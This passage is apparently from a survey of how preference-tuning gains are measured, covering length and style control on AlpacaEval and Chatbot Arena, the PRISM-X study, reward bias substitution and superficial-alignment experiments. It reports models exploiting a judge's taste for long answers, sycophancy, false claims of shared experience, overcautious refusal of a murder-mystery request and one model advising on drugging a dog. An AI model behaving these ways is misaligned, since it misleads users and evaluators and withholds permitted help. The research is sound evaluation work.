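The $\theta$ terms are the two models' overall strengths. $\Delta_x$ is the difference in length between their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of such differences, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how much extra length helps. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and the $\psi$ terms allow difficulty to affect the two models differently.

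After fitting the model, the researchers set every length difference to zero and average the predictions:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\Big]$$

The result still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns 60% into 40%.

Suppose a tuned model's answers are longer than the baseline's on 90 of 100 instructions and shorter by the same amount on the other 10. The judge prefers the tuned model 70% of the time when its answer is longer and 50% of the time when it is shorter, so its unadjusted win rate is 68%. In log-odds, the two rates are 0.85 and 0. If we ignore differences in difficulty between instructions, the predicted log-odds at equal length are halfway between them, at 0.42, or a win rate of 60%. The adjustment therefore attributes about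 8 of the model's 18 percentage points above 50% to length. This estimate depends heavily on the ten shorter answers, because they are the only evidence of how the model does when its answers are shorter than the baseline's.

Length control made it much harder to raise a model's AlpacaEval score by asking it for longer answers. GPT-4 Turbo's score now ranged from 41.9% when prompted to be concise to 51.6% when prompted to be detailed. Across 38 models, the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for this was fairly weak (p = 0.07).

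The correction also changed how the models ranked. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about two thirds as long as the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. A Mistral model tuned with DPO, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The largest drops in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

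### Style control on the Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, applies the same idea to human votes. The Arena already used Bradley-Terry to turn votes into a score for each model. Style control adds terms for how the two answers differ:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \mathrm{normalise}\!\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

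Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' scores (unrelated to the $\beta$ of the KL penalty), $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in A's answer, and $\gamma_k$ is that feature's effect on votes. The features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Dividing by the sum makes the differences relative, so a 20-token gap is large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but small between answers of 500 and 520. The ranking uses only the model scores, which is equivalent to predicting each contest with every $z_k$ set to zero.

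| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With a coefficient of 0.249, a one-unit increase in the normalised length difference raises the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. Formatting had much smaller effects, especially once the regression included length. Longer answers tend to contain more lists and headings, and the regression attributed most of the shared effect to length.

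When the regression included all four features, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Much of the two smaller models' original ranking therefore came from traits that voters reward in any model's answers.

AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, while the Arena estimates one for all models and prompts in a ranking. A shared estimate is harder for a single developer to manipulate, but it will correct too much or too little wherever voters' tastes differ from the average. For example, the Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in August 2025 its operators noticed that style affected votes on search-based answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. They made the unadjusted ranking the default for search while they studied the difference.

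The style-controlled ranking was still the default view for text in late October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the scores. The operators have also published their code, which LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes as Bradley-Terry with an extension for contextual features. In May 2026 they began counting votes from battles that interrupt an ordinary chat. They added two more terms for these votes, one to correct for any advantage the answer on the left has, and the other for any advantage held by models from the same company as the model the user had been talking to. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

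Researchers still use length-controlled AlpacaEval to measure preference tuning. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* that three rounds of a DPO-style method raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. They replaced the benchmark's usual judge with GPT-4o, which had also rated the training answers and written some of them, so the model may partly have learned to write what GPT-4o rates highly.

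### PRISM-X: the same people two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how much of a preference-tuning gain remains after adjusting for length and style, because its judges were people talking to the models about subjects they chose. The training data came from PRISM, for which 1,500 people in 75 countries rated models' answers in 2023. The researchers started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already preference-tuned, so they measured the effect of further tuning rather than of preference tuning as a whole.

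They trained two models from this baseline. They tuned the pooled model with ordinary DPO on everyone's choices, and the personalised model with a version of DPO that also learns ten vectors for each user and places them before that user's prompts. A fourth model received no further training but had a description of the user in its prompt. Some participants had an 8-billion-parameter version of this model and others had a 70-billion-parameter version. The description contained demographic facts and, in some cases, a summary of the user's earlier choices.

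In 2025, 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, returned to compare the four models without knowing which was which. Each held four conversations: one on any subject, one about their values, one about something controversial and one about their emotional wellbeing. They typed an opening prompt, saw all four answers in random positions and chose their favourite. They talked with every model for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them.

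Participants chose the personalised model's first answer 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the baseline's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. The table compares the other three models with the baseline, before and after adjustment using regressions that include answer length.

| Measure | Pooled tuning | Personalised tuning | Personal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, odds ratio | 1.31 | 1.46 | 0.80 |
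| The same, adjusted for length | 1.02 | 1.14 | 0.98 |
| Ranked best after the conversation, odds ratio | 1.60 | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Rating out of 100, difference in points | +4.3 | +5.8 | −3.6 |
| The same, adjusted for length | +2.5 | +3.3 | −2.0 |

An odds ratio of 1.31 corresponds to winning about 57% of direct choices against the baseline, and 1.46 to about 59%. Most of this advantage disappeared after the adjustment. The pooled model's odds ratio fell to 1.02 (95% interval 0.89 to 1.16), which is indistinguishable from no advantage. The personalised model kept a small advantage, with an interval of 1.00 to 1.29.

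The difference in length behind this result was small. First answers from the two tuned models were 71 characters longer than those from the two untuned ones. Compared with the baseline alone, they were 49 characters longer (355 versus 306), or about eight words. But in a regression that included four other traits, an answer's odds of being chosen rose by a factor of 1.57 for every 100 characters of extra length. At that rate, 49 characters would multiply the odds by about 1.25, which is most of the pooled model's 1.31.

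These answers were only two or three sentences long, so the same rate probably doesn't apply to an answer of several paragraphs. Eight words may also be enough to add another suggestion to such a short answer. The tuned models wrote longer answers even though the models in the original PRISM study had instructions to stay under 50 words, to reduce the influence of length.

More of the advantage remained after adjustment in the later judgements, including over half of the difference in ratings. Those adjustments are harder to interpret because they use the length of the whole conversation, which may be longer because the participant liked the model. The first choice doesn't have this problem because the answers were complete before anyone judged them.

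Personalisation added little. The personalised model led the pooled one in first choices, but the lead narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The two models did not differ significantly in their chances of being ranked best after a full conversation. Adjusting for length hardly changed the gap in first choices, as expected, since their answers were about equally long. Most of the gain therefore came from training on many people's choices, even though those people wanted different things.

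The original data contained no conversations about emotional wellbeing, so Kirk and colleagues used conversations on that subject to test whether the advantage extended to a new one. They found no significant loss. In first choices, the personalised model's odds ratio was 1.47 on the familiar subjects and about 1.44 on wellbeing, while the pooled model's was 1.35 and about 1.19. These estimates are uncertain enough that the pooled model could have had no advantage on wellbeing. In rankings after the full conversation, though, the pooled model's odds ratio was almost the same on both. This is evidence against a narrow form of prompt adaptation, but the same people wrote the training and test prompts and may have phrased them in similar ways.

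### Traits that concern style and traits that concern values

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score each conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits, then estimated how each trait related to ratings, holding the other traits and length fixed. Multiplying a trait's increase by its estimated effect gives a rough measure of how much the increase contributed to ratings.

| Trait | Increase with tuning | Rating points per unit | Product |
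|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length (hundreds of characters) | +2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.0 |

The products add up to about 6.0 points, while the two tuned models outscored the two untuned ones by about 6.9 on average. This agreement is encouraging, but the calculation assumes that the traits caused the ratings, and the experiment did not vary the traits independently.

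Specificity means giving concrete advice that fits the user's situation, so it is mostly a kind of competence, while length is mainly presentation.

Relationship-seeking is harder to classify. The grader looked for answers in which the model presents itself as a companion, builds emotional connection or claims to share the user's experiences. Warmth alone is a matter of tone, but a model that says it has also had a difficult colleague is making a false claim. If it does this more often after tuning, it has put closeness ahead of honesty.

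The sycophancy score also combines unwarranted flattery, excessive agreement and avoidance of disagreement, so we can't use it to tell whether tuning changed the models' tone or their values. Refusals did not differ significantly between the four models, so by that measure tuning did not change the balance between caution and helpfulness.

By this rough estimate, the two traits most likely to involve values contributed less than two of the seven points. This figure is a share of what people rewarded, so it is a poor guide to how much the model's values changed.

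### What the adjustment removes and what it misses

Answer length is partly a result of training, so adjusting for it can remove real improvements. Longer answers often contain more useful material. LMSYS acknowledges this, giving the example of a worked explanation on a reasoning question, which makes an answer both longer and better. In PRISM-X, the association between specificity and first choice fell by almost half, in log-odds, when Kirk and colleagues added length to the regression. Adjusting for length alone would therefore attribute some of the benefit of specific advice to length.

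It is also unclear how much a good measure should respond to length. Claude 2.1's length-controlled AlpacaEval score ranged from 18.2% to 30.3% depending on whether it was asked for concise or detailed answers, while Mixtral's ranged only from 23.0% to 23.7%. Claude's wider range may mean that the length correction was incomplete, or that its concise answers left out content that deserved credit.

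The regression can also wrongly attribute a change in values to length. Suppose the ten short answers in the earlier example are refusals, and the judge prefers them only 20% of the time instead of 50%. The plain win rate falls slightly, from 68% to 65%. But because short answers now do badly and long ones do well, the regression estimates a strong effect of length, and its prediction for equal length falls from 60% to 43%. The tuned model then seems worse than the baseline, although its 90 other answers still win 70% of the time. Including a term for refusals would prevent this error, but the evaluators would have to anticipate the need for it.

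A dishonest developer could exploit the same weakness. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The plain win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. They therefore added a mild penalty on large length effects, so that the regression first attributes poor results to the model. This reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the plain win rate.

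Other forms of manipulation have nothing to do with length. Tsai and colleagues note that a later study obtained a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% with a program that gave the same specially written response to every instruction.

Evaluators can only adjust for traits they have measured. The first version of style control had no term for tone, and newer models were becoming more expressive. Arena's *Sentiment Control* adds the number of emojis and a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, on which another language model rates each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Meta had customised that version of Llama to appeal to voters, according to a statement by the Arena's operators that Willison (2025) quotes on his blog.

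This correction may remove the effects of values as well as style. The classifier's instructions define a negative tone as slightly dismissive or mildly critical. An answer that tells a user their plan is unfair to a colleague could well receive that label, even if the model puts it politely. If voters disliked such answers, the regression would attribute their dislike to tone. A model that had learned to avoid criticism would then lose its advantage in the ranking, and the change in its values would go unnoticed.

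Evaluators who use a language model as the judge also have to correct for its biases. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. Overall, it ranked the four models in the same order as people did and gave length about as much weight. But it chose the model listed first as the best 44.9% of the time and the one listed last 7.2%, whereas people's choices were nearly even across positions. Random ordering prevents this bias from favouring one model, but the individual judgements remain unreliable. The simulated participants agreed with the real ones about the best model in 32% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance.

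### When developers optimise an adjusted score

Adjusting a finished comparison does not change the models. But developers also train models against adjusted rewards and choose between versions by their adjusted win rates, which creates pressure to raise scores in whatever way the adjustment still allows. Lamparth and colleagues call the result "reward bias substitution", in which suppressing one bias shifts optimisation towards another that is correlated with it.

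Their main experiment tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with GRPO, using the reward

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

where $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\lambda$ is 0, 4 or 8. They trained four models at each setting. With no penalty, the models' expressed confidence and factual accuracy stayed where they had been before tuning. The penalty therefore caused both the overconfidence and the lower accuracy on open-ended questions that came with the shorter answers. The models' scores on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage.

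An example shows how this can happen even if nobody changes the reward for confidence. Suppose the reference model gives long and short answers equally often, but 80% of its long answers are hedged and 80% of its short ones are confident. The reward adds one point for length and one for confidence, and the KL penalty has $\beta = 1$. The table shows how the best model behaves under the full reward and after a developer removes the point for length.

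| | Reference model | Tuned on the full reward | Tuned without the length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 50% | 61% | 36% |
| Confident answers | 50% | 61% | 73% |

Removing the reward for length raises confidence by another 12 points, because it had favored long answers, and the model's long answers were mostly hedged.

Testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers would not reveal the problem in this example, because the reward no longer depends on length, as intended, and still adds exactly one point for confidence. The change appears only in the answers the tuned model writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can separate a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or makes the model worse, even if the evaluators know the true quality of every answer. Measuring several traits in the tuned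 model's own answers can separate these outcomes. Of 30 published methods for correcting preference learning, none came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias without these side effects.

They recommend testing a correction with at least two starting models and reporting any change in length, confidence and sycophancy along with accuracy. The same precaution makes sense when reporting a length-controlled win rate. A gain that remains after adjusting for length may come from better advice, but it may also come from the model sounding more confident or agreeing more with the user. PRISM-X found that people rated more sycophantic conversations higher even at equal length.

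### Rewriting answers into a common style

Evaluators could instead remove differences in style before anyone judges the answers. A language model would rewrite both answers as plain paragraphs in the same tone, keeping every fact and recommendation, and the judge would see only the rewrites. Researchers already use rewriting to test which features a reward model responds to, as in the experiments that exaggerated lists or jargon and those that changed the opening of film reviews.

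The advice about the colleague's false expense claims shows how rewriting differs from regression. After rewriting, the plain answer and the numbered one with the sympathetic opening should be nearly identical, so a judge should not prefer either. The answer that recommends the audit team and the one that recommends a private word should still differ. Regression would count the extra sentence about the audit team as length, while a faithful rewrite would keep it. Rewriting also removes traits that nobody has listed, including the writing habits of particular models, because every answer ends up in the rewriter's style.

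Rewriting responses could also help separate flattery from other kinds of sycophancy. If a tuned model has only become more flattering, rewriting will delete the praise, and the model's advantage over the previous version should shrink. But if it has started to withdraw sound advice when users object, a judge or researcher will still see the changed advice.

The main risk is that the rewriter changes the substance, as when the rewriter in the film-review experiment also corrected typos. Removing an accurate hedge would also change the substance, by making the answer wrong. Matching length is riskier than matching layout, because the rewriter has to cut content from the longer answer or invent some for the shorter one. A sensible compromise is to standardise layout and tone but let length differ when the content differs.

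Rewriting can also obscure differences between answers that have nothing to do with style. Suppose a tuned model beats its predecessor 68% of the time with the original answers and 57% with rewritten ones. The drop may be due to style, or the rewriter may have blurred real differences in quality. Evaluators can check this with pairs in which one answer contains a known mistake. If the judge finds the mistake as often after rewriting as before, the drop more likely reflects style. They also need to record the stance each answer takes before and after rewriting, because a rewriter that softens "report her" into "consider your options" would hide the change in values they are looking for.

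## How much a few demonstrations, a prompt or the output layer can reproduce

Researchers can also estimate how much tuning changes a model by trying to reproduce its effects with much more limited methods. If a page of instructions makes a pretrained model answer as well as its tuned version, the pretrained model must already have had the abilities those answers needed. The experiments support this conclusion well for chat and less well for mathematics. Several researchers have gone further and concluded that later training mainly teaches a style. That doesn't follow, because some of the easiest changes to make are in what a model refuses to do or recommends.

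Most of these experiments compare a pretrained model with a finished chat model, so they measure SFT and preference tuning together.

### A prompt instead of training

The simplest substitute for preference tuning is a prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before each request. The assistant in these conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote them before the team designed any tests, and the team tried them on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

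The tests included about 200 pairs of answers covering helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other behaviour. A model passed if it favoured the better answer in a pair. The score for an answer $a$ to a question $q$ was

$$I(a,q) = \log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)}$$

This measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. It avoids penalising long answers, which tend to be less probable than short ones whatever the question.

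Adding the conversations to the prompt improved the models' choices, and larger models benefited more. Harmlessness improved too, although none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. Perhaps courteous, careful people in pretraining text rarely help with crimes, so the model infers that the assistant wouldn't either. In a separate test, larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones when the conversations were left out, but this trend appeared to reverse when they were included. A prompt can therefore change the values a model expresses without changing its parameters.

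Askell and colleagues then moved the effect of the prompt into the parameters, a procedure they call context distillation. They trained a model to treat ordinary text as the original model would if it had just read the conversations:

$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the set of conversations, $X$ is other text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. This differs from fine-tuning on the conversations themselves. A model given the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt assigns a high probability to 64 coming next, but fine-tuning a model on that list doesn't make it likely to start a new text with 64. On many tests the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones, though people who talked to both preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time. The same behaviour can therefore come from a prompt or from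 training, so finding that a prompt produces it doesn't show what kind of behaviour it is.

The study had no preference-tuned model for comparison. The InstructGPT evaluation included one, and a prompt with worked examples closed about half the gap in log-odds between plain GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Askell and colleagues also expected prompting to have limits, because a prompted model may imitate an honest assistant instead of being honest about what it can do. For instance, it may imply that it can book a flight.

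### The tokens that change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for the places in an answer where a tuned model departs from its base model. The tuned model first wrote an answer, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the question and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

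The token chosen by the chat version of Llama-2 7B was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Across three pairs of models, about 5–7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Many of these "shifted" tokens were greetings and connecting words such as "Thank" and "However", while most words that carried facts had not shifted. The differences were largest at the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues took this as direct evidence that tuning mostly teaches the style of an assistant.

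But "sorry", "cannot" and other words that introduce refusals or warnings were also among the tokens that shifted most often. Such words add little to the percentages because the base model predicts each token from the tuned model's text up to that point. After "I cannot", the base model will usually continue the refusal, so a change from helping to refusing may shift only one or two tokens in a hundred. Two answers to the user whose colleague is making false expense claims could give opposite advice with "Report" and "Talk" as the only shifted tokens.

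The percentages also overstate how similar the two models' own answers would be. The models' first choices differ at 22.3% of positions. If these differences were spread evenly and at random, the first would come at about the fourth or fifth token, but it probably comes sooner because differences cluster at the beginning. From that point, a base model generating its own answer would be writing a different text.

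### URIAL

Lin and colleagues next tried to produce the shifted tokens without training. Their method, URIAL, places a general instruction and three fixed examples, about 1,000 tokens in all, before the user's question. The example answers begin by engaging with the question, give numbered points and end with a summary. GPT-4 rated answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to 200 malicious or provocative ones.

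| Llama-2 7B | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of all six ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with a plain template | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Base model with a few ordinary examples | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Base model with URIAL, three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Base model with URIAL, eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 | 4.37 |
| Official chat model (SFT and RLHF) | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |

With stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than the official tuned versions, averaging 4.63 against 4.44 for Mistral 7B and 4.74 against 4.67 for Llama-2 70B. Lin and colleagues still recommend training for coding, mathematics and agents that act over many steps.

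Besides setting a format, URIAL's prompt describes an assistant that is honest, harmless and socially responsible, and that can refuse controversial topics. In one of its three examples, a user asks how best to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive. The eight-example version adds another safety example and four on other subjects. The safety rating rose from 4.29 to 4.97, while every other rating fell slightly. These results show that a short prompt can make a base model much safer, but not that layout and tone alone would do so.

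Models with similar safety ratings can also have different priorities. The 70-billion-parameter chat model and URIAL had almost the same safety score (5.00 and 4.96), yet the chat model refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, to avoid harmful content. Lin and colleagues say URIAL balances helpfulness and harmlessness more flexibly. If that difference holds generally, the prompt achieved a similar safety score without reproducing the chat model's caution.

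*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) later reported less favourable results for URIAL on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark in which each request has a follow-up. URIAL was competitive on the first request, but the official tuned models still did better except with Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B, two of the three base models in the original study. URIAL did much worse on the follow-ups, possibly because none of its examples includes one.

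### A thousand demonstrations

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*, which reports an experiment with slightly more training. The hypothesis is that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to teach those formats. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no comparisons or reinforcement learning. About 750 examples came from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the others in the consistent tone of a helpful assistant.

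Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Claude and 43% with GPT-4. DaVinci003 had gone through RLHF, but it had also started from a different pretrained model, so we can't infer from this comparison what RLHF would have added to LIMA. Only Alpaca, which had SFT on 52,000 examples, started from the same pretrained model as LIMA, and the workers tended to prefer LIMA's answers.

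Some of LIMA's success may have come from adapting to prompts like those in the test. One group of researchers wrote the training prompts and another wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, but the researchers acknowledge that the groups had been in contact beforehand. Of 50 test prompts they examined by hand, 43 had a training example in a related format. The effect was probably modest, since 80% of LIMA's answers met the request on 20 prompts without a related example, compared with 88% on the original 50.

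The most persuasive evidence for the hypothesis is that LIMA needed very few examples to learn some skills. Its fine-tuning data at first included no conversations with more than one exchange, yet 45.2% of its replies in 10 test conversations were excellent. After the researchers added 30 longer conversations to the data, that share rose to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. The model is very unlikely to have learned to hold a conversation from those 30 examples alone.

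LIMA was less consistent on safety. Its training data included 13 problematic requests with answers that declined all or part of the task and explained why. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog to stop it barking, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and discussed how to give it. The answer had the layout and tone of an assistant's reply but didn't object to secretly drugging someone else's pet, which suggests that the format carried over to this request without the caution shown in the 13 examples.

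### Gains that keep growing with data

Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of training examples, using a 7-billion-parameter model. Up to 16 times as much data from Stack Exchange brought no improvement in helpfulness as graded by ChatGPT. Later work found that this plateau depends on the measure. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps of reasoning. Accuracy on standard benchmarks followed a power law,

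$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is accuracy, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant for each model and task. If $b$ were 5, ten times the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The relationship can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy stops at 100%, but within the range they tested, the gains had not levelled off after the first thousand examples.

They then had GPT-4o sort the mistakes of models trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. Most of the improvement in format came with the first 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with more examples. This fits a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which style takes fewer examples to learn than competence.

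A win rate can fail to reflect the difference, as one comparison shows. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, then tested both on new GSM8K problems. GPT-4o judged the answers, with the same instructions as in the LIMA study.

| | Trained on LIMA | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
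| Preferred by the judge | 84.4% | 0.24% |

The judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong far more often. However, on questions requiring several steps of reasoning, the more accurate model had the higher win rate (57% against 20%). The mathematics model had also been trained on problems of exactly the kind in the test, so some of its accuracy advantage was probably prompt adaptation. All of these experiments used SFT, and none measured values.

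### An output layer that copies the tuned model

Badly chosen examples may prevent a prompt or a small dataset from reproducing a behaviour. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, avoided this problem by letting only one part of the network change and training that part to copy the tuned model directly.

A language model processes text through many layers, ending with a list of numbers $f(x_t)$ that summarises the text up to position $t$. The output layer, a matrix $W$, converts this summary into a score for every possible next token, $W f(x_t)$. Chen and colleagues kept all the base model's earlier layers, $f_b$, and added an adjustment $\Delta W$ to its output layer:

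$$\hat{l}_t = (W_b + \Delta W)\, f_b(x_t)$$

They chose the adjustment that brought the resulting probabilities $P^b_t$ as close as possible to the tuned model's probabilities $P^a_t$ at every position:

$$\widehat{\Delta W} = \arg\min_{\Delta W} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_t \,\|\, P^b_t\big)$$

The new layer can make some tokens more or less likely depending on what the summary contains. It cannot change how the network combines earlier tokens, so it cannot recover information missing from the base model's summary. Chen and colleagues call whatever the layer can copy "superficial knowledge".

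The table shows their results for Llama-2 7B, including versions with URIAL and with the LIMA data. Lower numbers are better for toxicity and harmful answers.

| Version | Mathematics accuracy | Toxicity | Harmful answers | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.037 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| With URIAL | 0.049 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Trained on LIMA | 0.058 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
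| With the new output layer | 0.140 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Tuned chat model | 0.230 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The new layer matched the tuned model on toxicity and harmful answers and nearly matched it on truthfulness, but it achieved only 53% of the tuned model's gain in mathematics. With the 13-billion-parameter model, it again eliminated toxic and harmful answers but achieved 62% of the gain in mathematics and 67% in truthfulness.

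In one sample problem, a customer buys three kinds of pastry, and the question asks for the total cost. The base model adds the three prices per dozen. With the new layer, it begins "To find the total cost", as the tuned model does, and correctly works out that the pastries cost $204, $160 and $330, but then adds these up to $894 instead of $694. The layer reproduced the tuned model's step-by-step working, which improved the answer, but not its ability to do the final sum. Across 100 test answers, the base model with the new layer matched the tuned model's probabilities closely over roughly the first 10 tokens and less well after that.

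Chen and colleagues describe the copied knowledge as mostly stylistic patterns, which suits "To find" better than refusals. On their safety test, changing only the output layer was enough to make the model withhold harmful answers it had previously given. This shows that the base model's summary already distinguished harmful requests well enough for a new output layer to produce different responses to them, but not that the difference in response was only stylistic.

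The perfect safety scores may also exaggerate how closely the two models' priorities matched. A model that refused everything would get the same zero scores for toxicity and harmful answers as one that refused only dangerous requests. To compare priorities, we would need to know how often each model refuses reasonable requests, such as the one for a murder mystery twist.

In the LIMA row, training on 1,000 good demonstrations slightly improved the model's mathematics and truthfulness but raised its rate of harmful answers from 0.66 to 0.84. A base model often fails to answer a question at all, so teaching it to answer like an assistant can make it more useful to someone with bad intentions. Here, learning the format made harmful answers more common, whereas the tuned chat model gave fewer of them than the base model.

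### The shortest program

A prompt, a dataset and a new output layer are hard to compare with one another. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put them on a single scale by treating each as a computer program that uses the model. They define a task $T$ by its inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of reaching a score $\delta$ with access to a model's parameters $\theta$ is the length of the shortest program that does it:

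$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or new parameters it needs, in compressed form, but not the model itself or standard software libraries. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then that having a pretrained model reduces the program needed for many useful tasks from very long to short.

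Nobody can compute the exact minimum program length, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs from prompts, small training sets and added parameters, and recorded the best score at each length. Prompts scored best among the shortest programs, small training sets among those of medium length, and added parameters among the longest. With one program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), the pretrained 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 solved 72.2% of GSM8K problems. Before adaptation, none of the three pretrained models they tested solved more than 29.6%.

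This definition also explains the finding that performance keeps growing with data, because each target score can have its own complexity. OLMo 3 reached 78.4% with a program about the size of a small image file, and even the largest programs scored little higher. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the output-layer method to GSM8K, it was long and inaccurate compared with their other programs. They see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if a single layer can read it.

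Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training, which here includes SFT and later stages. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 needed a program of about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) to reach its best score on GSM8K. It needed about 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey rules such as using only lowercase letters. A smaller model, SmolLM3, needed 6.2 gigabytes for GSM8K. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) brought little further benefit. The researchers summarise this as a fall from megabytes or gigabytes to less than a kilobyte.

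Post-training therefore made these abilities far easier to reach, as well as raising the best scores. But both models were post-trained on GSM8K and IFEval training data, so part of the fall may reflect practice for these tests. The paper repeats the comparison on translation and a logical inference task to separate the two effects.

The figures for OLMo 3 also fit poorly with the idea that format is the easy part. Most IFEval rules concern form, yet reaching the best IFEval score took a program about five times as long as the one for mathematics. The two scores aren't equivalent, and shorter programs may exist. Still, program length evidently depends on what a model has difficulty doing reliably, and that can include following strict rules about form.

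### Why a cheap change can be a change in values

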